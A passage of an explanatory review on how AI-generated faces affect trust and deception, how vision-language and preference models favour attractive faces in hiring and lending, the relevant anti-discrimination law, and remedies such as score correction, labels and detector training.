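| Crude fake, no picture | 2.43 → 1.94 | 13.4% → 9.8% |

The journalist's profile made the false tweets slightly more believable, and about 13 more people out of 417 said they would engage with them. But the profile also claimed a relevant profession and included a link, so these effects can't be attributed to the face alone. The health organisation's profile had no face and raised belief by nearly three times as much, even though participants thought it looked less authentic than the journalist's. Apparent expertise may have mattered more than a convincing person.

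Ruffin and colleagues designed their study to compare whole profiles rather than faces alone. Isolating the effect of the face would require giving the same journalist a real photograph in one version of the profile and a synthetic face in another. Engagement is also an imperfect measure of successful deception, because 54 participants chose to engage with at least one tweet they considered inaccurate, some of them to correct it or make fun of it.

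### AI portraits of real people

People can also use AI to make flattering portraits of themselves. Long, Xiao and colleagues tested whether this makes them seem more trustworthy in *Perceptions of AI-generated profile pictures* (2026). They used the app Remini to generate new professional-looking portraits of 12 people from stock photographs. In December 2023, 817 American adults each saw three pictures, either all photographs or all AI-generated. A caption credited each picture to a photography agency or to an AI tool, and for some participants the caption was false.

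The AI portraits scored about 0.21 points higher for picture quality on a 7-point scale. They did not make the people in them seem significantly more socially attractive (a blend of attractive, likable and warm) or more trustworthy. The gain in trustworthiness was 0.12 points on a 9-point scale (95% confidence interval about −0.11 to 0.34). The AI caption slightly lowered ratings of the picture but, on average, not of the person.

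The participants most relevant to deception are those who saw an AI portrait credited to a photographer. The published coefficients imply that the portrait lowered trustworthiness by about 0.10 points in this group, with an interval for the change from roughly −0.41 to 0.22. StyleGAN2's lead would be about 0.45 points on this scale, so the experiment is good evidence against an effect that large.

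Two differences in method likely explain why the result differs from the earlier rating experiments. Long and colleagues kept the person the same, so the generator had less freedom to produce a more average or more attractive face. They also compared its pictures with professional stock photographs instead of Flickr pictures, which would shrink any advantage from looking like a professional portrait. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and it used only one app and 12 people.

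### Synthetic faces on fake accounts

Two large Twitter studies suggest that synthetic profile pictures were rare. *AI-Generated Faces in the Real World* (2024) reports 7,723 among almost 15 million profile pictures, or 0.052%. In *Characteristics and prevalence of fake social media profiles with AI-generated faces* (2024), Yang, Singh and Menczer estimated that at least 0.021% to 0.044% of active users had a GAN face, or about 10,000 accounts on a typical day. Their method relies on a regularity in GAN pictures and isn't designed to catch faces from diffusion models. The share today could be much higher.

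These are shares of all accounts, not of fake ones. Suppose, for illustration, that one account in 20 were fake. Then 0.052% of all accounts would be about 1% of the fakes, and most deceivers on Twitter would not have used a synthetic face. But some did. Yang and colleagues collected 1,420 accounts with synthetic faces and found them spreading scams and spam and amplifying coordinated messages.

In the larger count, accounts with synthetic faces had fewer followers and attracted less engagement than other accounts. This doesn't show that the faces were ineffective, because the accounts were often newer, many were registered in bulk, and Twitter suspended them more often, all of which would keep their audiences small. A fairer comparison would be with fake accounts of the same age that had stolen photographs or no picture.

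### What the documented cases show

Investigators have found synthetic faces in espionage and influence operations since 2019, when a fake LinkedIn user with an AI-generated face connected with government officials in Washington. Mink and colleagues cite the case as proof that the threat is real. Although the face did not immediately give the deception away, the case does not show that the officials would have refused the same request from a profile with an ordinary photograph.

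*BLADERUNNER* (Wong, 2022) describes an operation that the research company Graphika calls Spamouflage Dragon. In autumn 2019 its accounts used stock photographs to push messages about Hong Kong, and by the end of that year it had begun to use StyleGAN faces. A reverse-image search can trace a stock photograph by finding other copies online, but a newly generated face has no earlier copies. This would be reason enough to switch, even if nobody trusted the new faces more. Wong also suggests, only as a hypothesis, that symmetrical, attractive faces benefit from a halo.

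Ruffin and colleagues mention invented journalists and soldiers who spread false stories during the war in Ukraine. Here too, the use of synthetic faces is documented, but not their effect on readers. These cases date from 2019 to 2022, so they are a poor guide to how people use current generators to deceive. Fraud can also succeed without a face. In 2019, criminals used a cloned voice to cheat an energy company out of about $250,000.

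### Small effects and large numbers

A small advantage can still do harm if a deceiver reaches enough people. The number of extra victims is

people contacted × usual success rate × relative increase in that rate.

If a fraudster contacts a million people and normally deceives one in 1,000, a face that raises the success rate by 5% produces 50 more victims. The face costs almost nothing, so even a tiny gain is worthwhile for the fraudster. People who would usually refuse a stranger may also be close to agreeing, and a slightly more pleasant face could persuade them.

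The 5% is invented, though the arithmetic is sound. Experiments have measured a difference in ratings, but nobody knows how much it affects the money people lose or the lies they believe. The effect was small or absent when people had information beyond a face, as it also was in the hiring experiment by Alvero and colleagues. In a real scam, people can also consider the age of the account, shared contacts and the request itself, and the platform may remove the account before it reaches many people.

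Deceivers could use trustworthy-looking faces before image generators existed. If the average trust ratings of real faces have a standard deviation of half a point, the most trusted of three random photographs would score about 0.42 points above average, which is more than StyleGAN2 faces' lead over real ones. In Nightingale and Farid's experiment, choosing a woman's picture over a man's would have raised the rating even more. A fraudster can choose among synthetic faces in the same way, so the generator may still add something, but a stolen photograph can already look very trustworthy. Unlike stolen photographs, a generator can supply unlimited new faces of any age, sex or ethnicity, none belonging to a real person who might find it on a stranger's account. That advantage would remain even if people trusted synthetic faces no more than real ones.

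## Who gains and who loses when looks sway a judgement?

Vision-language models react more strongly to a beauty filter on women's faces than on men's. In a hiring experiment, people rated real candidates lower after seeing attractive AI-generated ones. There is little evidence so far that employers or lenders use vision-language models to judge faces. If they did, most anti-discrimination laws would not forbid them from favouring people simply for being attractive.

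### Women, men, age and race

Gulati and colleagues also tested whether the beauty filter changed the answers of seven vision-language models equally for men and women. For each of the 91 questions, they compared the answers for original and beautified portraits, calculating the test statistic H separately for the 231 men and the 231 women. They then compared the two sets of H values with a Wilcoxon test, which ranks the 91 differences between them by size. H was usually larger for women in all seven models (*p* < 0.001).

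By this measure, a woman's treatment depends more on whether she looks attractive than a man's does. The models may be more sensitive to women's looks, or the filter may have altered women's faces more, since it also made them look more feminine. Dividing the change in a model's answers by the rise in human attractiveness ratings for the same faces would help to separate these explanations.

In five of the seven models, all but Qwen2-VL and Pixtral, the answers for men and women also differed more after the filter. This could hurt the women who seem to benefit, because the models' gender differences followed stereotypes closely. In pairs such as chief executive and secretary, sex had a significant effect 93.2% of the time, and in every such case the models gave the stereotypically male job to men more often. A filter might therefore make the models more likely to judge a woman confident,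 but also more likely to label her a secretary. The reported increase covers all 91 questions together, so it may not hold for the job pairs.

Race affected the answers less consistently. Of the 84 tests on jobs with racial stereotypes, 30 were significant, and 28 of those matched the stereotype. The models were also least likely to describe White people as immigrants or foreigners and most likely to describe Indian people that way.

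The beautification filter reduced racial differences in the answers of Phi 3.5, Molmo and Pixtral, and age differences in Pixtral's. Gulati and colleagues suggest that it makes faces of different races look more alike and makes older people look younger. If so, the smaller differences are hardly a gain for fairness, since people would have to hide their race or age to benefit. The filter had less effect on the answers for Asian and Black people than for other groups, and tended to have more effect for middle-aged people than for old people.

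The published statistics cast some doubt on the racial comparison before and after the filter. The ranks of 91 differences add up to 4,186, so if the filter had no effect, the positive and negative differences would each account for about 2,093. For LLaVA 1.5 the reported sum is 76, which would be overwhelming evidence of an effect, yet the paper marks it as not significant. The researchers apparently left many questions out of this test, although they describe it as covering all 91. The result for women is more reliable because it is strong and has the same direction in every model.

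### Real candidates among synthetic ones

The hiring experiment in *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* mainly tested how attractive faces affect the real people judged alongside them. It also gave some evidence on whether attractiveness increases trust.

Alvero and colleagues asked 570 American adults to assess applicants for a Customer Success Associate job. Each profile contained written qualifications and a picture, but no name or location. Everyone first rated the same four candidates, which showed how strict each participant was. The researchers then split the participants at random into three groups of about 190 and showed them 20 more profiles.

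Eight of the twenty profiles had the same written qualifications for every group, but their faces were ordinary, retouched or attractive AI-generated ones, depending on the group. The other twelve, mixed in with these, showed real people and were identical for everyone. Participants rated each candidate's hireability and trustworthiness from 1 to 7 and decided whether to advance them to an interview.

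| Candidates | Outcome | Group that saw ordinary photographs | Group that saw retouched photographs | Group that saw AI-generated faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight with varied pictures | Hireability | 5.42 | 5.46 | 5.53 |
| Eight with varied pictures | Advanced to interview | 82.5% | 82.7% | 84.8% |
| Eight with varied pictures | Trustworthiness | 5.28 | 5.31 | 5.36 |
| Twelve identical real people | Hireability | 5.26 | 5.26 | 5.07 |
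| Twelve identical real people | Advanced to interview | 77.4% | 78.2% | 72.5% |
| Twelve identical real people | Trustworthiness | 5.22 | 5.23 | 5.00 |

These are raw averages, so the researchers adjusted for how strictly participants had rated the first four candidates. The AI-generated faces then raised their candidates' hireability by 0.162 points and trustworthiness by 0.130, but the increase in interviews was not statistically significant. The twelve real candidates lost 0.146 points for hireability and 0.172 for trustworthiness. Retouched photographs did not help the people in them or hurt the other candidates.

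The loss was small for any one real candidate, but together the real candidates lost more interviews than the candidates with AI-generated faces gained. On average, each participant in the AI group advanced about 0.6 fewer of the twelve real people (12 × 4.9%) and about 0.2 more of the eight with AI-generated faces (8 × 2.3%).

The evidence is only moderately strong. Alvero and colleagues had preregistered a prediction that the real candidates would lose, so they used one-sided tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. After correction for the three outcomes, the *p*-values were 0.037 for both hireability and interviews and 0.011 for trustworthiness. Two-sided tests with the same correction would give about 0.07 for the first two, so only the loss of trustworthiness would remain significant.

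The AI-generated faces were also unusually attractive, even compared with the average for the best generator in the same project, so ordinary AI-generated portraits might do less damage.

### Contrast or suspicion

The most obvious explanation is a contrast effect, in which something looks worse after people have seen something better. Alvero and colleagues cite experiments from the 1980s in which people found others less attractive after seeing very attractive people. In hiring, an ordinary applicant could look plainer after several striking faces and, because of the halo, seem less capable and trustworthy.

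A simple model shows whether the numbers fit. Suppose that

rating = value of the qualifications + *b* × (attractiveness − standard),

where *b* is the strength of the halo and the standard is how attractive the participant expects a candidate to be. If the AI-generated faces raise the standard by Δ, every real candidate loses *b* × Δ. The AI-generated faces were 2.76 points more attractive than the photographs they replaced, so their candidates gain *b* × (2.76 − Δ). Adding the gain and the loss for hireability gives

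2.76 × *b* = 0.162 + 0.146,

so *b* is about 0.11 and Δ about 1.3. The trustworthiness figures give nearly the same *b* and a Δ of about 1.6. Swapping eight of the 20 faces for ones 2.76 points more attractive raises the average by 1.1 points, so a shift of this size is plausible. The model would also explain why the AI-generated faces gained so little, since they raised the standard that participants applied to them too. This isn't a test, however, because two results can always be matched by choosing two unknowns.

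The order of the profiles gives the contrast explanation less support. If participants compared each candidate with the last face they saw, real people shown straight after an AI-generated face should have been rated lowest. Their two ratings were slightly higher instead, though not significantly. Real people's ratings also didn't clearly fall further as participants saw more AI-generated faces. Participants' standard may have shifted early, since the AI group's first two profiles after the split always had AI-generated faces.

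The faces may instead have lowered ratings because they were artificial. Other volunteers had usually recognised them as AI-generated, and participants who noticed something fake may have become wary of all the applicants, which would fit the larger drop in trustworthiness. However, participants rated the candidates with AI-generated faces as *more* trustworthy, which counts against this explanation. The two sets of faces also differed in polish and ethnic make-up. The real set included two White and two East Asian people, while the AI set included two Indians and two Brazilians.

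The retouched photographs can't show whether beauty or artificiality caused the loss. Retouching raised the score on an automated attractiveness measure by only about 0.13 points, and nobody checked whether people noticed any improvement. A better experiment would add one group that saw equally attractive photographs of real people and another that saw plain AI-generated faces. Beauty would be the likely cause if the first group showed the same loss, and artificiality if the second did.

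### Where software sees people's faces today

Automated interviews are already common, though estimates vary widely. A survey by the recruitment company Greenhouse found that 63% of 2,950 active job-seekers in five countries had completed an AI-led interview, according to Entrepreneur's *Job-Seekers Are Facing a ‘Jarring’ New Interview Experience*. A survey by the research company Gartner put the share at 18%, according to The Irish Times' *Human resources doesn’t need to be the CIA* (2026).

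AI can interview candidates without judging their faces. Over 60% of the 100 largest American companies used the interview platform HireVue, according to a Stanford study cited in Money Talks News' *It's a 'Paradox'*. A HireVue representative told the reporters that the platform evaluates candidates only on their answers. This is the company's own account, but it is consistent with its newer AI interviewer, which works by voice.

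Some software analyses applicants' faces to detect deepfakes, which are AI-generated imitations of a person. The security company Clarity, for example, examines facial movements, eye motions and lip-syncing in video interviews. The Irish Times points out that such a system could wrongly flag honest applicants. Their looks could affect the result even though the software doesn't rate them. In the study by Doh and colleagues, programs that label a face as male or female made far more mistakes with women who looked unhappy. Those error rates don't apply to deepfake detectors, which are different programs, but the detectors may also fail more often on some kinds of face.

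None of these reports describes an employer asking a VLM whether an applicant looks honest. Gulati and colleagues warn that companies are rapidly adopting such models for recruitment, but they cite a 2019 newspaper story about interview software at Unilever, which predates current VLMs. They also list credit among the areas in which attractiveness sways human judges, but give no example of a lender showing borrowers' portraits to a model. On this evidence, the risk remains hypothetical for hiring, lending and dating profiles.

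Laboratory tests do show what could happen if employers took this step. The researchers behind *PopResume* (2026) had VLMs score pictures of résumés with and without a synthetic profile photo. They estimated the direct effect of a characteristic such as race, which is

average score of group B with group A's qualifications − average score of group A with the same qualifications.

Adding photos noticeably increased this effect in 8 of 20 comparisons. The photos varied by demographic group, not by attractiveness. But because image generators tend to make Black faces less attractive than White ones, an apparent effect of race could partly be an effect of looks.

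The *FairLens* (2026) test lets VLMs answer "cannot tell", an option the seven-model experiment did not offer. It has 38 multiple-choice questions about a person's picture (21 on hiring, the rest on legal and healthcare matters) and 31 open questions. Some models reliably chose "cannot tell" but still reasoned from appearance in their open answers, so refusals should not be treated as proof of fairness. The open answers are weaker evidence of bias, because some of the questions prompt the model to name misleading cues, and a model can name a cue without relying on it.

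If employers were to let VLMs compare portraits, applicants born with attractive faces would gain, but so would those who edited their photographs, at the expense of equally qualified applicants who did not. Cherep and colleagues found that edits to lighting, framing and background could change which candidate a model preferred, and they expect people to discover such weaknesses through competition or deliberate attack.

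### When looks are irrelevant to the task

Suppose a lender's software gives a woman a better credit score because her portrait is attractive. If her looks don't help predict whether she will repay, the higher score is a mistake, and another borrower with the same finances may pay more because of it. People disagree about whether the mistake is also wrongful discrimination.

Treating a loan applicant worse for her looks is arguably wrongful, because she did little to choose them and they have no bearing on the decision. The disadvantages also accumulate over a lifetime. Alvero and colleagues cite research that links attractiveness to higher pay, better treatment in hiring and lighter criminal sentences.

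The opposing view is that a decision isn't discriminatory merely because it rests on an irrelevant trait. An employer who favours applicants with a firm handshake is being foolish, but few people would compare this to excluding a race. Unattractive people don't form a community with a shared history of exclusion, and no clear line separates them from everyone else. Differences in taste also give them some protection. Two raters agree only moderately on who is attractive, so an applicant whom one recruiter finds plain may appeal to the next.

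Software could remove that protection. If five employers each reject a quarter of equally qualified applicants because of their looks, and their tastes are unrelated, the chance that all five reject a given applicant is 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%. If all five use the same model, and it judges the same photograph the same way each time, the chance is 25%. Real employers' tastes overlap, so the actual difference would be smaller. Kathleen Creel, who co-wrote the Stanford study, calls this problem "algorithmic monoculture" and said in reporting quoted by Money Talks News that it is one reason AI in hiring is dangerous.

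Standards of beauty are also tied to race, age and sex, so a preference for attractive faces can further disadvantage groups that already suffer discrimination, even if nobody intends it. Doh and colleagues make this argument when they describe algorithmic lookism as a structural harm, meaning one that arises from many systems working in the same direction.

An employer might reply that faces do predict success. *AI odhadne vaši osobnost z fotky*, an article in the Czech trade magazine Computertrends, describes a study of the LinkedIn photographs of more than 96,000 people with MBAs. The researchers used a machine-learning model to estimate five personality traits, including conscientiousness and extraversion, from each face. The estimates correlated with the graduates' schools, their starting salaries and how often they changed jobs.

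This is a poor defence because the prediction may be circular. If employers pay attractive people more, a model can predict salary from a face by picking up that bias, without detecting any ability. An employer who hires by the model's score repeats the bias and creates more data that seem to confirm it. To rule this out, researchers would need to show that the scores predict the quality of people's work as judged by assessors who have never seen them. The study does not endorse the practice and calls inferring personality from faces inherently discriminatory.

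Human recruiters also judge by appearance, and do so inconsistently, so their decisions are not necessarily neutral. This supports using a model only if it is less biased than the recruiter, and many decisions can be made without showing a face to either.

Judging people by their looks is a mistake when looks are irrelevant to the decision. It becomes an injustice mainly when the mistake affects the same people in one decision after another, which is more likely when many organisations use the same software. A bias toward attractive faces is therefore more serious in a model that screens applicants for hundreds of companies than in a single recruiter.

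### Jobs in which looks count

For some jobs, appearance is arguably a qualification. Gulati and colleagues asked about eight such jobs: model, actor, personal trainer, estate agent, salesperson, news anchor, influencer and public relations specialist. An OpenAI language model generated the list and three of the researchers refined it, so it reflects common assumptions about these jobs rather than evidence that looks improve performance.

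A fashion model's appearance is part of what the client pays for, but an attractive salesperson may sell more only because customers are subject to the halo. If an employer is allowed to cater to that bias, it is hard to explain why it shouldn't be allowed to cater to customers who would rather buy from a White person. One answer is that racial exclusion does far greater harm, so society has a stronger reason to forbid it even when it is profitable. This justifies treating the two cases differently, but it doesn't make the preference for good looks fair to a plain salesperson who knows the product better.

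American law lets an employer require a particular sex if it is a "bona fide occupational qualification", meaning that the business could not otherwise do its essential work. In 1981 a federal court in Texas rejected Southwest Airlines' claim that its marketing image entitled it to hire only women as flight attendants. The airline's business was transporting passengers safely, which men could also do. By the same reasoning, a fashion house could choose models by their looks, but a software company would have little excuse for choosing sales staff that way. However, the ruling was about sex, and the law behind it would not have stopped the airline from hiring only attractive people of both sexes.

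Even when looks are a legitimate criterion, a VLM's rating of a portrait is weak evidence. A broadcaster hiring a newsreader can watch candidates read the news, which also shows their voice and composure, as a photograph can't.

### What the law covers

Most anti-discrimination laws list the characteristics they protect, and attractiveness is rarely among them. In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin, and other federal laws add age and disability. Appearance is not among the nine characteristics listed in Britain's Equality Act 2010, although the Act treats severe disfigurement as a disability. France's Labour Code, however, covers physical appearance, and the human rights law of Washington, D.C., covers personal appearance.

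People can sometimes challenge a preference for good looks indirectly, through discrimination law. Money Talks News reports, citing the US agency that enforces it, that employers may not use selection criteria that disproportionately exclude a protected group. If a model that favoured attractive faces rejected far more Black applicants as a result, those applicants could challenge its use, and the employer would have to show that the criterion was necessary for the job. Someone rejected only for being plain would have no such claim.

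The EU's AI Act lists software that filters job applications, evaluates candidates or assesses creditworthiness as high-risk, but does not list dating services. Once the duties for high-risk systems take effect, developers will have to check their data for biases that could harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. EU equality directives cover sex, racial or ethnic origin, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation, but not looks. The Charter of Fundamental Rights is broader, because it bans discrimination on "any ground such as" those it lists. But the EU's Court of Justice declined in 2014 to treat obesity as a protected ground in its own right, which makes a successful claim about attractiveness less likely.

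The Act also bans two practices related to the halo. Employers may not use AI to infer workers' emotions from their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. Nobody may use AI to sort individuals by biometric data, such as measurements of the face, to infer their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. An employer who asks a VLM whether an employee looks sad may therefore be breaking the law, but asking whether she looks trustworthy probably falls outside both bans, because trustworthiness is neither an emotion nor one of the listed characteristics.

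The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, restricts important decisions based *solely* on automated processing. In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can count as such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it. Executives at Greenhouse and Deel, Clarity's new owner, told The Irish Times that their systems only flag information for a person to review. Human review can take a system outside the restriction, but it does little to protect against a bias that the reviewer may share.

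## What reduces the two effects?

The surest remedy for both effects is to leave the face out. Where the picture has to stay, the best results so far come from human preference models, in which a simple correction removed most of the link between scores and attractiveness. The tests on vision-language models described below measured gender or racial bias, so they are only a rough guide to how the halo would change. For synthetic faces, the main remedies are labels and training in spotting fakes, which warn people about where a face came from but don't change how it looks.

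### Changing what raters are asked

Developers could reduce the bias at its source, people's choices between pictures. In the ranking experiment by Mannering and colleagues, asking about quality instead of taste weakened the bias but didn't remove it. This difference was significant in a one-sided test (*p* = 0.028), but a two-sided test would give about 0.056, just above the usual 0.05 threshold.

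The simulated leaderboard suggests that ranking by quality instead of taste has little practical benefit. When the generated faces were much more attractive than the real ones, their lead corresponded to a win rate of about 68% if participants ranked by taste and 66% if they ranked by quality.

Rewording the question is easy, but it changes what developers learn. Asking which pictures look sharper doesn't tell them which ones people like. Rewording also doesn't correct the comparisons they have already collected.

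A different instruction may not be enough to reduce raters' bias. ImageReward was the least affected of the five preference models, and the people who ranked its training images first described each picture in writing and scored its quality. Mannering and colleagues suspect that this made them look more closely at the picture itself. In their own experiment, slower participants showed less bias, but the difference was not statistically significant.

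A more detailed caption can also reduce the attractiveness halo after training. When the researchers replaced the caption "a photo of a face" with a description written by a language model, the correlation between attractiveness and score tended to fall, and for ImageReward it disappeared.

### Correcting a preference model's scores

Mannering and colleagues also corrected the scores of preference models that were already trained. The new score is

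Ŝ = S + β₀A + β₁,

where S is the original score and A is the attractiveness of the face as estimated by a separate neural network. The method learns the numbers β₀ and β₁ from examples. In an invented case, β₀ is −0.5. A picture that scores 8.0 and shows a face with an attractiveness of 0.9 loses 0.45 points and drops to 7.55. Another picture scores 7.8, but its face has an attractiveness of only 0.2, so it loses 0.10 and ends up ahead at 7.70. β₁ shifts every score equally and doesn't affect the order.

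The method chooses β₀ and β₁ to minimise

(change in the scores)² + λ × I(A; Ŝ).

I denotes mutual information, which measures how much can be learned about one quantity from another and is zero when they are independent. Increasing λ puts more weight on removing the link with attractiveness and less on keeping the scores close to the originals.

The researchers made 10,000 pictures with each of five image generators, used 1,000 to set the correction and tested it on the other 9,000. The table gives the correlation between attractiveness and score, averaged over the five generators.

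| Preference model | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| HPSv2.1 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| HPSv3 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| MPS | 0.19 | 0.03 |

The correction changes the scores very little. For HPSv3 scores of pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5, it reduced the correlation with attractiveness from 0.33 to 0.09, which implies that the corrected scores still correlate with the original ones at about 0.97.

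Ignoring attractiveness should make a model slightly worse at predicting people's choices, because people do prefer attractive faces. The researchers didn't measure how much worse, and they didn't train a generator on the corrected scores to see whether its faces stopped becoming more attractive.

The correction also depends on the network that estimates attractiveness, which matched the yes-or-no labels on celebrity photographs 81% of the time. If its estimates are wrong for some group, the correction will be wrong for that group too. Mannering and colleagues acknowledge this and regard the finding about instructions as more durable.

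The correction also leaves a problem with leaderboards. The researchers set it separately for each generator, and the first term of the formula keeps that generator's average score almost unchanged. This stops a model from favouring the prettier of two pictures by the same generator, but a generator whose faces are all prettier keeps its advantage. Removing that advantage would require a single correction for all the generators together.

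### Instructing or adjusting a vision-language model

A VLM's written answers are harder to correct than a single score. The simplest remedy is to tell the model to ignore looks. In *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), researchers told the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B not to judge people by race, gender, age, body type or other physical characteristics, then had it write stories about people in pictures. Its gender-bias score fell by about 8%, from 27.32 to 25.22.

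*Mitigating Bias in Large Vision-Language Models via Counterfactual Ensemble Decoding* (2026) compares a reworded prompt with a method applied while the model generates its answer. The method combines the model's predictions from several counterfactual perspectives, so that a single view of the person's gender influences the answer less. The scores measure how unevenly each model applied stereotyped words to men and women, and lower is better.

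| Remedy | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen3-VL | InternVL2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.34 | 11.68 | 9.28 |
| Reworded prompt | 8.92 | 10.06 | 9.04 |
| Counterfactual ensemble decoding | 5.27 | 6.50 | 6.80 |

On average, the reworded prompt again reduced the bias by about 8%, while the decoding method reduced it by 38%. If the halo shrank by the same proportions, the 16-point gap in trustworthiness that Gulati's team found between original and beautified faces would fall to about 15 points with the reworded prompt and 10 with the decoding method. This is only a guess, because gender bias and the attractiveness halo may respond differently. Researchers could test it directly on the 924 portraits from the filter study.

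To adapt the decoding method to attractiveness, the software could use a beauty filter to make a more attractive version of an ordinary portrait, then average the model's answers to the two. But if an applicant sends in a portrait that is already beautified, the software can't recover the original face.

Other researchers have tried to reduce several biases at once, which could suit attractiveness because it overlaps with age and gender. *Beyond Attribute-Centric Fairness* (2026) presents examples from two models that generate both text and images. Before the intervention, the models mostly generated images of White, middle-aged men when the prompt didn't specify a person's background. Afterwards, the people in the images were more varied, and the models described workers in less gendered terms. The examples don't show how large the change is, or whether attractive people still received more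 flattering descriptions.

Debiasing can also lower a model's general performance. *Guardrail-Agnostic* cites earlier work in which the drop was significant, so a fair test should report both bias and general performance.

### Removing the photograph or allowing "cannot tell"

Leaving out the photograph avoids these trade-offs. *PopResume* advises employers to consider whether a job requires a photo at all, because photos sometimes strengthened demographic bias in its résumé test. Removing the photo can't eliminate racial bias, since a name or an address may still reveal someone's background. It should work better against the attractiveness halo, because written qualifications rarely reveal how attractive a person is.

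The protection lasts only while the face stays hidden. A recruiter who looks up an applicant on LinkedIn or meets her in a video interview can form the same impression later. Removing photos is also impractical for a dating service.

Letting a model answer "cannot tell" is a partial remedy. If a model gave that answer for 90% of faces and its guesses about the other 10% showed the full 16-point gap, the gap across all faces would be only 1.6 points. However, the FairLens results suggest that this option can remove the halo from multiple-choice answers but leave it in open-ended ones.

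### Labelling faces as artificial

The most common proposal for human viewers is to tell them that a face is synthetic. Liefooghe and colleagues found that participants trusted faces less when they were labeled "artificial". All the faces were real, so the loss of trust must come from the label alone. Trust fell only when participants saw both kinds of label, so the contrast between "real" and "artificial" seems to cause the drop. The label didn't affect how well participants remembered the faces.

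An earlier version of the work, *Faces merely labelled as artificial are trusted less* (2022), reports three experiments with 399 people. The loss of trust didn't depend on how attractive or trustworthy the face looked, and changing participants' attitudes to AI didn't reduce it. A simple model of this result is

trust = *a* + *b* × attractiveness − *c* × label,

where the label is 1 for "artificial" and 0 for "real". The label lowers trust by *c* for every face. Two labelled faces therefore remain as far apart as before, and the more attractive one still has the advantage. On this evidence, labelling can offset the extra trust in synthetic faces but leaves the halo intact.

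The same result explains how a label can harm real people. A viewer usually can't tell from the face whether the label is correct, so a wrong label lowers trust as much as a correct one. Wrong labels could be common if platforms relied on detection software. Suppose a detector caught 95% of synthetic faces and wrongly flagged 1% of real ones. If 0.052% of a platform's million profile pictures were synthetic, as in the larger Twitter count, the detector would flag about 490 synthetic faces and 10,000 real ones, so about 95% of the labels would be wrong. If 5% of the pictures were synthetic, about one label in six would be wrong.

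Manos Tsakiris of Royal Holloway, one of the researchers who worked on the conformity experiments, said in the university's announcement that teaching people about synthetic faces may make them less gullible but also less trusting in general. His team's follow-up experiment supports this, because participants who knew that some faces were synthetic conformed less overall.

### What a label does while people look

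Most studies of labels ask for a rating afterwards, so they can't show whether the label affected how people looked at the face or only what they reported. Mitrevska and colleagues addressed this by separating the true origin of a face from the origin stated on its label.

The researchers first asked 169 people online to judge how likely it was that each of 320 Stable Diffusion faces was made with AI. Only 82 faces reliably looked artificial. In the laboratory, 30 other people then saw 120 AI-generated faces and 120 photographs for four seconds each. Each face had the label "Made with AI", the label "Made by a human" or no label, and many of the labels were false. The researchers recorded electrical brain activity and eye movements.

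The true origin of a face made no clear difference to the brain responses, but labels may have. An early response linked to noticing something unexpected was 0.19 microvolts larger for correctly labelled faces than for unlabelled ones (95% interval −0.03 to 0.40). A slightly later response, linked to reconsidering what one sees, was 0.17 microvolts larger when the label was false (−0.02 to 0.36). Both intervals include zero, so these results are only suggestive. The labels had no clear effect on the response associated with emotional significance.

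The eye movements give firmer evidence. When the pictures had a label, people looked at about 4% more points on the AI-generated faces, but hardly any more on the real faces. Each pause was about 5% shorter, and the total viewing time didn't clearly change. The label was in the corner of the picture, so part of this may come from people glancing over to read it.

Mitrevska and colleagues conclude that viewers have little basis for rejecting a false label. This claim is weakened by their having set out to use faces that people could recognise as artificial. They also don't explain how they got from 82 validated faces to the 120 used in the laboratory. The experiment suggests that people notice labels and perhaps weigh them against the face, but not that labels protect anyone from deception, because the researchers didn't measure trust.

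The researchers suggest labelling human-made pictures as well, since people may assume that an unlabelled picture is genuine. But Liefooghe's team found that the contrast between the two labels lowered trust in faces called artificial, so showing both side by side would make a wrong label more damaging to a real person.

### Learning to spot synthetic faces

Training people to recognise synthetic faces would reduce the need for labels, but the gains so far are modest. In Nightingale and Farid's experiment, people who had learned about common flaws and received feedback after every picture reached 59% accuracy, compared with 48% for untrained people.

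Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, used faces from the newer StyleGAN3. Their training took about five minutes. Participants saw examples of flaws, such as a tooth in the middle of the mouth or an odd hairline, and practised on ten faces with feedback. The researchers tested people of ordinary ability and "super-recognisers", who are exceptionally good with faces. They measured sensitivity with

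*d′* = *z*(share of synthetic faces called fake) − *z*(share of real faces called fake),

where *z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. Someone who can't tell the two kinds apart scores 0, and a negative score means calling real faces fake more often than synthetic ones. The last column of the table gives approximate figures implied by the published averages.

| Group | Synthetic faces called fake | *d′* | Real faces called fake |
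|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ability, untrained | 31% | −0.49 | about 46% |
| Ordinary ability, trained | 51% | −0.07 | about 51% |
| Super-recognisers, untrained | 41% | 0.02 | about 37% |
| Super-recognisers, trained | 64% | 0.74 | about 36% |

Trained participants of ordinary ability called 51% of synthetic faces fake, compared with 31% without training, but they called real faces fake just as often. Training corrected their tendency to find synthetic faces more real than photographs, but only super-recognisers ended up better than chance. When participants had to pick the synthetic face from a pair, training raised accuracy from 42% to 48% for the ordinary group and from 54% to 64% for super-recognisers.

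This kind of training depends on visible flaws, which tend to disappear as generators improve. Knowing the person shown may not help either. A study by Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025) is titled *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*.

Detection software can help people identify AI-generated faces. Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues (2022), in *The Value of AI Guidance in Human Examination of Synthetically-Generated Faces*, had 1,560 people judge 18 faces alone and 18 more with help from a detector. Seeing the detector's verdict improved their accuracy, but seeing a heat map of the areas that influenced it did not. Practice is unlikely to explain the improvement, because the people who saw only heat maps had practised just as much. But people who rely on the verdict also repeat its errors, so real faces would still sometimes be mistaken for fakes.

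### Watermarks, provenance records and the law

If a generator marks a picture when creating it, people don't have to guess its origin later. Nightingale and Farid called for generators to add watermarks, which are patterns in an image that software can detect and people usually can't see. A generator can also attach a provenance record, which is signed information stating which tool made or edited the file. A screenshot discards the record, and heavy editing can damage a watermark. People who run an open generator on their own computer may be able to switch off both.

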